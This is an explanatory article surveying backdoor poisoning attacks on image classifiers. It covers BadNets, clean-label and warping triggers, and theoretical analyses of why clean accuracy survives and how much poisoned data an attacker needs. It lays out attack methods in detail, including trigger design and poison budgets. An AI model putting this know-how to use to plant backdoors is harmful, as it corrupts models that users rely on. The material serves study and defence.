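# Backdoor attacks and trigger overfitting: how a trigger is learned, why clean accuracy survives, and what removes the backdoor

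## What is a backdoor attack?

A backdoor attack targets the training of a machine-learning model. The attacker alters a small part of the training data so that the trained model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets in anyone who knows a secret password. In a neural network, the backdoor is stored in the same numerical weights that the network uses to process ordinary inputs, so there is no hidden code to look for.

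*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described one of the earliest backdoor attacks on a deep neural network and is still the usual reference point. It considers a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and outsources the training. The user sends a design to a provider, gets trained weights back, and tests them on images that the provider has never seen. If the accuracy is high enough, the user accepts the model. A backdoored model passes this test because none of the test images contains the trigger.

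The user fixes the network's architecture, so the provider can only choose the weights. The attack would be trivial if the provider could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a single ordinary network could both perform the original task and respond to the trigger.

### The BadNets experiments

Their first test used MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. An honestly trained network classified 99.5% of unseen digits correctly. To plant the backdoor, Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner that was always dark in the originals, gave the copies a wrong label of their choice and added them to the training set. Then they trained the same network design on the enlarged set. In some runs they had to adjust the step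 size or batch size to make training converge, which a dishonest provider could also do.

They repeated this for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some runs it fell slightly. On digits with the bright pixel, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. In a harder version of the attack, the trigger makes the network read every digit as the next one up, so that a 3 is read as a 4. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but also raised the error on ordinary digits.

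The second test was closer to real use. Gu and colleagues took a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed limit or warning signs. As triggers they used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. They pasted the trigger onto training images of stop signs and relabelled those images as speed limits. They do not report what fraction of the sign images they poisoned.

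| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that isn't visible in the averages but that a careful user might notice. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was a single photograph, it shows that a trigger added digitally during training can later work as a physical object.

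They then checked whether the backdoor would survive retraining for a new task. They kept the convolutional layers of the American network (the earlier layers, which pick out visual features) and retrained the fully connected layers after them on clean images of Swedish signs, in five categories. The resulting network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network built the same way from an American one without the backdoor. When the trigger was on the sign, the backdoored network's accuracy fell by about 13 points, to 61.6%, while the other network's fell by 2.5 points, to 70.2%.

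The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the abstract of *BadNets* comes from a strengthened version of the backdoor. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below that of a network without a backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary signs also slipped, to 68.3%. With or without this strengthening, the retraining left the trigger-sensitive layers unchanged, so the experiment is a fairly mild test of what retraining can do. The surviving backdoor was also weaker than the original. It made the network err more often but no longer steered signs to a label the attacker had chosen.

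### The attacker's two goals

A classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights, $\theta$, to make the training loss small. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ grows as the network's prediction for $x$ gets further from the correct label $y$.

The attacker has two further ingredients. The trigger function $T$ takes an ordinary input and returns the same input with the trigger added, and the target label $y_t$ is the output that the attacker wants for every triggered input. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write training on poisoned data as a sum of two parts. With $n$ clean examples and $m$ poisoned ones that all carry the target label, it is

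$$\theta_{p} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L(\theta, T(x_j), y_t)\right].$$

The left-hand sum represents the ordinary task and the right-hand sum represents the backdoor. Training lowers their total without treating the two sums differently.

The poison fraction is the attacker's share of the training set, $m/(n+m)$. *SoK* (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) instead divides by the size of the original training set, which gives $m/n$. The two numbers are nearly equal for small $m$, but a set with as many poisoned as clean examples counts as 50% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

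Write $\theta^{*}$ for the weights that honest training would have produced. The attacker wants both of the following to hold on new inputs:

$$\Pr\left[f_{\theta_p}(x) = y\right] \approx \Pr\left[f_{\theta^{*}}(x) = y\right]$$

$$\Pr\left[f_{\theta_p}(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right] \approx 1$$

The top line concerns clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. It should match that of a model without a backdoor, and it usually comes close because ordinary inputs seldom contain the trigger. The bottom line is the attack success rate (ASR), in the form given in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes test images that already belong to the target class. Without it, a digit classifier without a backdoor would appear to have an ASR of about 10%, because about a tenth of the test digits already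 have the target label.

Attackers differ in how much they control. In *BadNets*, the provider runs the whole training process, which Guo and colleagues call full control. Under partial control, somebody else trains the model and the attacker can only slip examples into the data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an even weaker attacker, who knows neither the network's design nor the rest of the training set. They also added a useful check by testing the model with wrong triggers. In their face-recognition experiments, glasses other than the trigger pair did not activate the backdoor.

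### True and false labels

The stop sign relabelled as a speed limit is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and changes their labels to the target. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, describe this as still the most widely used setting for evaluating backdoors. Its weakness is that anyone looking at the images can see the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues showed that a simple classifier is enough to find some of them. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained the classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and ranked the whole set by how badly each label fitted. About 20 of the 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned.

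Clean-label poisoning avoids this because the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels correct. For example, if the target class is "bird", the attacker might add a small black-and-white pattern to the corner of a bird photograph and keep the label "bird".

Simply adding the pattern to correctly labelled images hardly works. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets attack to such images, it exceeded a 50% success rate for only one target class, even at 25% poisoning. A network that can already recognise a bird from its shape and feathers doesn't need the pattern in the corner to classify it. Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned birds harder to recognise before adding the pattern, using small distortions that a person would overlook, so the pattern became the easier clue. Later attacks need far less poisoned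 data. In *Narcissus* (2022), a clean-label attacker who has examples from only the target class plants a working backdoor by poisoning 0.05% of the training set.

### Patches, blends and warps

The bright pixel and the yellow square are patch triggers, which overwrite a small region of the image. Whole-image triggers slightly change the entire image.

Chen and colleagues blended a second picture $k$ into the original like a faint watermark:

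$$T(x) = \lambda k + (1-\lambda)x,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second picture shows. In one experiment $k$ was random noise, and they added 115 poisoned faces to a training set of about 600,000. They used $\lambda = 0.2$ in training, where an inspector might look, and $\lambda = 0.5$ at test time, where perhaps nobody would. The ASR was 97.43%, and clean accuracy was 97.82% against 97.83% for a clean model. When they tested the same model at $\lambda = 0.1$, the ASR was 1.83%. So an ASR always belongs to a trigger of a particular strength at test time, and it makes little sense to compare two attacks without checking this.

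A warping trigger bends the image instead of adding anything to it. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) shifted the pixels of each picture very slightly, according to one fixed, smooth map. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the network reached 94.15% clean accuracy and an ASR of 99.55%. People asked to tell altered images from originals were wrong about 28% of them, compared with less than 8% for each of four earlier kinds of trigger.

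However, networks trained on the warped images alone tended to learn pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran corrected this by adding images with other, random warps and their true labels, which forced the network to respond to the chosen warp. This suggests that a network may learn a different trigger from the one the attacker intended.

### Adversarial examples, adversarial training and fine-tuning

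An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a trained model err. The attacker searches for this change without altering the training data or the model.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the attack by fixing in advance a set $S$ of changes that the attacker may make. The size of that set is the perturbation budget. A common choice lets every pixel change by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. Without a budget, an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and claim success.

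Adversarial training prepares a model for such attacks by training it on the worst case that the budget allows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The term $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ is the loss on an input $x$ after a change $\delta$, still measured against the true label $y$. The attacker chooses the change within the budget that makes this loss as large as possible, which is the inner $\max$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these worst-case losses over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The defender chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimize this average, which is the outer $\min$.

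In practice the inner search is approximate. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever a step leaves the budget, moves back to the nearest allowed point. The network then trains on the altered input instead of the original. Against the strongest attacks they tried, the resulting networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. Any protection the method gives is against changes inside $S$, with no guarantee for changes outside it.

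Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller dataset, to adapt it to a new task or correct its behaviour. It may adjust all the weights or only those in some layers, as in the Swedish sign experiment.

### Two meanings of "surviving adversarial attacks"

The claim that a backdoor survives adversarial attacks is ambiguous. It can mean that the model still returns the target label when a triggered image is perturbed within the budget, so that $f_{\theta_p}(T(x)+\delta) = y_t$ for the perturbations $\delta$ in $S$. It can also mean that the trigger still works after adversarial training, whether that training is used from the start on the poisoned data or applied later to a model that already has the backdoor.

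Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish trigger robustness from backdoor robustness. Trigger robustness means that the trigger still works after changes in camera angle, distance or lighting distort it, while backdoor robustness means that the backdoor survives changes to the model, such as fine-tuning or pruning neurons. Their distinction separates changes to the input from changes to the weights in the same way, though it does not specifically address adversarial perturbations or adversarial training.

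A backdoor can survive small perturbations to the input without surviving a change in training, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a triggered image might keep its wrong label under every small perturbation in a normally trained network, even though adversarial training on the same poisoned data prevents the backdoor from forming. Testing survival under perturbation requires only one finished model and a set of perturbed images, while testing survival under a change in training requires training a new model and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) again.

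## Why does clean accuracy stay high?

A backdoored model keeps its clean accuracy if it can learn the trigger without changing how it handles ordinary inputs. A linear model with three training points shows how this can happen.

### A backdoor in two coordinates

Each input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$. $x_1$ carries the ordinary content, and $x_2$ is zero in all clean data, like the corner pixel in *BadNets* that was dark in every original digit. The clean training data are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. The attacker copies $(1,0)$, sets $x_2$ to 2 and labels the copy $-1$, so the poisoned point is $(1,2)$.

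The model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Least squares chooses the weights that make the squared differences between scores and labels as small as possible. Here it can fit all three points exactly:

$$w_1 = 1, \qquad -w_1 = -1, \qquad w_1 + 2w_2 = -1.$$

The solution is $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. On clean inputs $x_2$ is zero, so the score is $x_1$ regardless of $w_2$. A model trained on the two clean points alone would give the same scores on clean inputs, so no test on clean data could distinguish the two models. When the attacker sets $x_2$ to 2, the score becomes $x_1 - 2$. The score of the point $(1,0)$ drops from 1 to $-1$, and the model assigns it the target label. An input with $x_1 = 3$ would still score 1 with this trigger, so the attacker would need a larger $x_2$ to flip its label.

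The trigger also keeps the false label from interfering with the ordinary task. Suppose the attacker had relabeled the copy but left it at $(1,0)$. The training set would then contain the same input with both labels, and least squares would lower $w_1$ from 1 to 1/3. With the trigger present, the model can fit the false label by adjusting $w_2$ and keep $w_1$ at 1.

### Unused directions in the data

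In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove a general version of this for linear classifiers. The inputs have $d$ coordinates, but the clean data lie in a subspace of dimension $s < d$ (in the example above, $d = 2$ and $s = 1$). The trigger is a fixed vector perpendicular to this subspace. The attacker adds it to examples of the source class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to misread, and then relabels them.

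The proof constructs a classifier that does what the attacker wants. Let $v^{*}(x)$ be the score of the true classifier and $R$ the largest size that this score reaches on clean data. Let $u(x)$ measure how much of the trigger is in the input, so that it is 0 for clean inputs and 1 for triggered ones. For a target label $t$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the classifier takes the sign of

$$v^{*}(x) + 2R\,t\,u(x).$$

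On a clean input the added term is zero, so the score is unchanged. On a triggered input the added term is twice as large as any clean score, so the sign is always $t$. This classifier makes no errors on the poisoned training set, so an algorithm that minimizes training errors will also reach zero errors. With enough clean and enough poisoned examples, standard results in learning theory then guarantee, with high probability, that whatever error-free classifier the algorithm produces will be accurate on new clean inputs and return the target label on new triggered ones.

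The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction works with probability at least $1-\delta$ when $d$ is at least on the order of $s\log(s/\delta)/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest clean point. On average, a random vector of length 1 has a fraction $s/d$ of its squared length inside a given $s$-dimensional subspace. With $s = 10$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the part inside the subspace has a length of about 0.03. Adding the vector can't move a clean point across the true boundary unless the margin is smaller than that.

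For some linear models, the poisoned model matches the clean one exactly on clean data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) studies training that also penalizes large weights. The poisoned example consists of the trigger alone, which would be $(0,2)$ in the two-coordinate example. The weight vector splits into a part along the trigger and a part perpendicular to it. The loss on clean examples depends only on the perpendicular part, the loss on the poisoned example depends only on the part along the trigger, and the penalty is the sum of a penalty on each part. Training therefore solves two separate problems, and its solution for the clean data is the same as it would be without the poison. A poisoned point that keeps some ordinary content, such as $(1,2)$, would shift $w_1$ slightly under the same penalty.

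Peinemann and colleagues mention that unused directions may exist in pixels that never vary and in table categories that are the same for every entry.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum describe the poisoned model as the result of "learning two classifiers in one". One matches the true classifier on ordinary inputs, and the other gives the attacker's answer on triggered inputs. Memorization capacity measures how much of this added behavior a learning problem allows.

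Take a class of classifiers $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers, and a true classifier $h^{*}$ that belongs to it. Choose $k$ sets of inputs $X_1, \dots, X_k$ that don't overlap. The class can memorize these sets on top of $h^{*}$ if, for every way of assigning labels $b_1, \dots, b_k$ to them, it contains a classifier $\hat{h}$ with

$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^{*}(x)\right] = 1,$$

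where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. The memorization capacity is the largest $k$ for which such sets exist. For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that an allowed trigger produces from the source class.

In this framework, a successful attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least 1. With a capacity of $k$, the attacker can plant $k$ different triggers at the same time. For the linear classifiers above, the capacity is at least $d - s$, so it is at least 1 in the two-coordinate example.

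The capacity is 0 if the clean data fill a solid convex region and the classifier is a flat boundary through the origin that cuts the region, because any tilt of the boundary changes the labels of some ordinary inputs. But a backdoor can still be possible when clean data fill the whole input space. In Manoj and Blum's example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes $s$ times along the line, and the model can change its prediction up to $d$ times. The capacity is then at least $(d-s)/2$, rounded down, because two spare changes are enough to relabel a single point, which has probability zero under the clean data.

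These theorems assume two roughly balanced classes, a set of classifiers that contains a perfect one, and an algorithm that finds a classifier with the fewest training errors. Deep networks meet the last assumption only loosely, because gradient descent (the step-by-step method that trains them) follows one path through the possible weights and doesn't search them all. A positive capacity means that the set contains a backdoored classifier, but training might not find it. The guarantees for new inputs also rest on VC dimension, a classical measure of the set's complexity. Manoj and Blum note that such arguments don't explain why neural networks generalize.

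### When a margin limit blocks the poison

Spare dimensions don't help the attacker if the training algorithm can't use them. Manoj and Blum consider an algorithm that requires every training point to score at least 1 in the direction of its label and limits the length of the weight vector to $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest margin achievable on the clean data. The attacker may move an input by at most $\gamma$.

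Suppose the algorithm did fit both kinds of data. Then there would be some clean point $x$ with the label $-1$ for which

$$w\cdot x \le -1 \quad\text{and}\quad w\cdot(x+\eta) \ge 1,$$

where $\eta$ is the trigger. Subtracting gives $w\cdot\eta \ge 2$. Since $w\cdot\eta$ can't exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $\eta$, and $w$ is no longer than $1/\gamma$, the trigger must be at least $2\gamma$ long. This contradicts the limit on the attacker, so with enough poisoned examples the algorithm can't reach zero loss.

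The two-coordinate example shows the same effect even though its trigger is longer. Its clean margin is 1, so the weight vector can have length at most 1. Fitting the clean points requires $w_1 = 1$, which forces $w_2 = 0$. The poisoned point $(1,2)$ then scores 1 instead of its target of $-1$.

A defender could treat the remaining loss as a warning that someone has tampered with the data, but this alone wouldn't produce a clean model. The defender would also have to know the clean margin in advance, which is hard when the only available data may be poisoned.

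### When clean data vary along the trigger

In photographs, almost every pixel varies, so there may be no completely unused direction. Suppose a clean test input in the two-coordinate example has a small stray value $e$ in $x_2$. Its score is then $x_1 - e$, which does little harm. But if the attacker had used a much fainter trigger, with the poisoned point at $(1, 0.1)$, an exact fit would need $w_2 = -20$ and the clean score would be $x_1 - 20e$. Clean accuracy therefore depends on how much the clean data vary along the trigger compared with the trigger's length.

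Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, turn this into bounds on the error. In their setting, each training example has a probability $\rho$, the poison fraction, of receiving the trigger $\eta$ and the target label. They measure error by the risk, the average loss when one compares the model's predicted probability with the correct one. Let $r_{\text{poi}}$ be the model's risk on the mixture of clean and poisoned data it trained on. Let $q$ be the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger, taking whichever class gives the larger value. For squared error, with a constant $C$, the bounds on clean and triggered inputs are

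$$r_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poi}} + Cq}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{triggered}} \le \frac{r_{\text{poi}} + Cq}{\rho}.$$

At a poison fraction of 5%, the bound for clean inputs multiplies the shared numerator by about 1.05, while the bound for triggered inputs multiplies it by 20. So a model that has learned the mixture well can't do badly on clean inputs, which make up 95% of the mixture, but it could still do badly on triggered ones. These bounds are upper limits, and the actual errors may be far smaller.

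The quantity $q$ depends on both the trigger and the clean data. It shrinks as the trigger gets longer, and for a given length it is smallest when the trigger points in the direction where the clean data vary least. If the clean data don't vary in some direction, $q$ is zero there and a trigger of any length succeeds, as in the two-coordinate example. For data with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution that varies in every direction, Wang and colleagues show that even in the best direction the trigger's length must grow roughly with $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

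They checked the role of the poison fraction on MNIST, with a faint 2-by-2-pixel patch as the trigger:

| Poison fraction | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 99% | 42% | 100% |

On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changes until most of the training set is poisoned. A network can learn MNIST from a small share of the usual data, so I expect clean accuracy to fall sooner on a harder task.

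The theory assumes that clean data thin out steadily with distance from their class average, and that the trigger is long enough relative to its component along the direction between the classes. The results on direction and length also assume that the model learns the poisoned mixture about as fast as it would learn clean data. Wang and colleagues argue that this holds for classical methods such as nearest neighbours. For a deep network, the assumption already includes much of what needs explaining, which is that training learns both tasks. Their definition of success is also loose, since it only requires both risks to stay within some constant factor of a clean model's risk as the dataset grows. Peinemann and colleagues object that this factor could be very large.

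### Why a faint trigger can hurt clean accuracy

Clean accuracy doesn't always stay high. Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel patch and varied the patch's pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255. At a value of 1, clean accuracy was 82% and the network gave the target label to 51% of triggered images. A stronger trigger, with a value of 30, improved both figures for the attacker, to 93% and 99%.

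*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) explains the gain in clean accuracy for linear models whose number of input coordinates is comparable to the number of training examples. A poisoned example with a faint trigger looks almost like an ordinary member of the source class with a wrong label, so it pulls the model away from the true classifier. A strong trigger makes the poisoned examples easy to fit, so they have little influence on the weights that matter for clean data. The effect on accuracy depends on the training set being finite, because random variation in a limited sample adds noise to the weights, and a weaker clean signal is more easily lost in that noise. For two classes of CIFAR-10, Flynn and colleagues calculate that this noise accounts for about 20% of the variance in the model's score.

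Flynn and colleagues also find that as the training trigger gets stronger, the attack success rate peaks and then falls. Wang and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but they use the same trigger in training and testing, while Flynn and colleagues strengthen only the training trigger. The two-coordinate example behaves the same way. If the poisoned point is $(1,a)$, an exact fit gives $w_2 = -2/a$, so a stronger training trigger makes $w_2$ smaller in magnitude. A test trigger of 2 lowers the score by 2 when $a = 2$ but by only 0.5 when $a = 8$, which is too little to flip $(1,0)$.

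The proofs cover linear models and Gaussian data. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise in clean accuracy and the same peak in attack success in experiments with ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on two CIFAR-10 classes.

### Learning the features and the trigger together

Unlike the results above, *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) follows a two-layer neural network through training. It models an image as a row of patches. One patch contains a useful feature, drawn from $K$ possible features, whose sign gives the correct label. The others are background patches that contain noise. The attacker uses dirty-label poisoning and replaces one background patch with the trigger.

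At each step of gradient descent, every training example pushes the weights along the patches it contains. Clean examples push them along the features, while poisoned examples push them along the trigger. Poisoned examples also push the feature weights the wrong way, because each still contains a real source-class feature with a false label. If there are few poisoned examples, the clean examples easily outweigh this wrong-way push. If the trigger is also perpendicular to all the features, learning it doesn't disturb the feature weights.

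Li and Liu compare the process to a race. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $m$ the number of poisoned ones, and $\sigma_0$ the size of the random starting weights. Ignoring constants and the learning rate, their estimates of the time needed to learn a feature of length $\lVert u\rVert$ and a trigger of length $\lVert v\rVert$ are

$$T_{\text{feature}} \approx \frac{n}{n-m}\cdot\frac{K}{\sigma_0\lVert u\rVert^{3}}, \qquad T_{\text{trigger}} \approx \frac{n}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma_0\lVert v\rVert^{3}}.$$

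With 1% of the examples poisoned, the factor $n/(n-m)$ is about 1.01, so the poison barely delays the learning of the features. The trigger appears in few examples, but it is the same every time, whereas each feature appears in one example out of $K$. With ten features of length 1, the network learns the trigger first if the trigger is longer than about 2.2. According to the formal theorem, the trained network reaches both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate with high probability, and learning the features takes time of the same order as in clean training.

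The conditions are strict. The features and the trigger must all be perpendicular to one another, the poisoned examples must be a vanishing share of the training set, and only the first layer's weights can change in training. The number of coordinates in a patch, $d$, must be so large that $\sqrt{d}$ far exceeds the number of training examples. Read literally, this last condition means that 10,000 training images would require patches with far more than 100 million numbers each, while a whole CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. Real networks also have many trained layers and build their features during training, instead of starting with features already separated into patches.

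Li and Liu's experiments with real images still fit this explanation. On MNIST, they trained on sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images, and clean accuracy at each size varied by no more than about 0.2 percentage points as the poison fraction rose from 1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones during the first five passes through the data, as expected if the network learns the trigger first.

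## How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

An attacker can make a backdoor easier to learn by poisoning more examples or by using a stronger trigger. For images, the trigger seems to matter more. Abad and colleagues trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers, varying the poison fraction and the trigger's size, position and colour, and found that trigger size had more influence than the poison fraction. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculate how an attacker can trade trigger strength against the poison fraction in a model small enough to solve exactly.

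### A neuron that can detect the trigger

The clean data form two classes with the same Gaussian noise. The source class, with label $+1$, is centered at $\mu$, and the target class, with label $-1$, is centered at $-\mu$. The attacker takes a share $\pi$ of the source class, adds the trigger $\alpha v$ to each example and changes its label to $-1$. The unit vector $v$ is the trigger's direction, and $\alpha$ is its strength. Since the source class makes up half the data, the poison fraction of the training set is $\pi/2$.

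The model is a single quadratic neuron,

$$f(x) = w\cdot x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u\cdot x)^2 + c,$$

which predicts the source class when $f(x)$ is positive. Without the middle term it would be an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term measures how far the input lies along a direction $u$, squares that distance and weights it by $\beta$. Least squares sets $w$, $\beta$ and $c$, as if the training data were unlimited.

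$S$ is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between them, measured in standard deviations of the noise. At $S = 1.5$, the best clean classifier gets 93.3% of inputs right. Multiplying the trigger's strength $\alpha$ by $T$ gives $A = \alpha T$, the distance the trigger moves an input in the same units. Seddik and Seddik assume that, after rescaling the data so the noise is equal in every direction, the trigger is perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so a clean model doesn't react to it.

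The analysis compares two ways of training. With frozen features, $u$ keeps its random starting direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the trigger, so the squared term contributes almost nothing and the model is effectively linear. With learned features, $u$ can change direction during training, and the analysis sets it to the direction that responds most strongly to the trigger.

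On clean data, both classes are equally spread out along the trigger direction. The squared term then carries no information about the label, and training sets $\beta$ to zero. The poisoned examples change this because they all lie about $A$ units out along that direction and all have the label $-1$. A large square now predicts the target label, so training makes $\beta$ negative. For small $\pi$,

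$$\beta \approx -\pi\,\frac{1+2S^2}{2(1+S^2)}\,A^2.$$

When the attacker adds the trigger to a test input, the square is about $A^2$, so the squared term changes the score by about $\beta A^2/2$, which is proportional to $\pi A^4$. A linear model can only give the trigger direction a negative weight, proportional to $\pi A$. A triggered input lies $A$ units along this direction, so its score under the linear model changes in proportion to $\pi A^2$.

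For example, with $S = 1.5$, $\pi = 0.0001$ and $A = 10$, a typical source input scores about 0.69. The trigger lowers this score by less than 0.01 in the linear model but by about 0.34 through the squared term. A clean input lies about one unit along the trigger direction instead of ten, so the squared term affects its score about a hundred times less.

### Trading poison for trigger strength

To keep the same ASR with less poison, the attacker has to hold $\pi A^2$ constant if the features are frozen and $\pi A^4$ constant if the model learns them. The required strength $\alpha$ therefore grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ with frozen features and only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ with learned ones. If the attacker cuts the poison to a hundredth, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with frozen features and about 3.2 times stronger with learned ones. Doubling the trigger's strength lets the attacker remove three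 quarters of the poison with frozen features and fifteen sixteenths with learned ones. Abad and colleagues found a trend in the same direction, although patch size isn't quite the same as $\alpha$.

For an ASR of $a$, in the limit of very small poison fractions, the full formulas are

$$\alpha_{\text{frozen}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\pi}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{learned}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\pi}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{S\left(S+\Phi^{-1}(a)\right)}{1+2S^2},$$

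where $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $a$ of the area to its left. For an ASR of 90% this point is 1.28. With $S = 1.5$ and $T = 1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.76, and the required strengths are:

| Poisoned share of the source class, $\pi$ | Strength with frozen features | Strength with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 |

At $\pi = 0.01$, the limit formula for learned features underestimates the trigger strength needed. In Seddik and Seddik's exact solution, a trigger of strength 6 gives an ASR of only about 80%, and reaching 90% takes a strength of nearly 8. At $\pi = 0.0001$, the formula and the exact solution nearly agree.

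Learning the features reduces the amount of poisoned data the attack needs but doesn't raise its maximum success rate. With $S = 1.5$ and very little poison, the ASR can't exceed about 98.5%, whether or not the features are learned and however strong the trigger is. The clean data fix the model's weight along the difference between the classes, and because of noise in that direction, the model still classifies a few triggered inputs correctly.

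Both formulas divide by $T$, which is large when the trigger points in a direction where the clean data vary little, so these triggers need less poisoned data. Wang and colleagues and Flynn and colleagues also find that low-variance directions suit the attacker best. Seddik and Seddik comment that triggers along high-variance directions need less poisoned data, but this contradicts their own definition of $T$.

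The analysis assumes that $u$ points exactly at the trigger, but the ASR can be nearly as high when it doesn't. When Seddik and Seddik trained $u$ together with the other weights, at $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.1$, its overlap with the trigger was 95% of the maximum for $A = 4$ and 64% for $A = 16$. In both cases the ASR was within 0.03 of the best that any direction could give. The less demanding scaling applies once the overlap exceeds roughly $\pi^{1/4}$ of its maximum, which is 10% at $\pi = 0.0001$.

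### What happens to clean accuracy

The poison makes the model slightly more likely to predict the target class, so accuracy on clean source inputs falls in proportion to $\pi$, while accuracy on clean target inputs rises by the same amount. These changes cancel in the average, so overall clean accuracy changes only in proportion to $\pi^2$. This holds whether the features are frozen or learned.

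Seddik and Seddik's conclusion that the attack leaves a defender no first-order sign to detect is true of overall accuracy. But a defender who measured accuracy separately for each class could in principle see a small shift. With a faint trigger, $S = 1.5$ and $\pi = 0.01$, each class moves by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Tests on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the theory on pairs of classes from three image datasets, including the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. With $\pi = 0.01$, they report:

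| Data | Trigger strength | ASR, learned features | ASR, frozen features | Clean accuracy, learned / frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 97% | 15% | 97% / 85% |
| MNIST | 5 | 100% | 59% | 97% / 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 53% | 33% | 71% / 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 99% | 42% | 71% / 66% |

The gap in ASR is large, but the MNIST models also differ by 12 points in clean accuracy. In the theory, the two kinds of model have the same clean accuracy when $\pi$ is small. The trained models must therefore differ in something besides the trigger detector, and that difference may also account for part of the gap in ASR.

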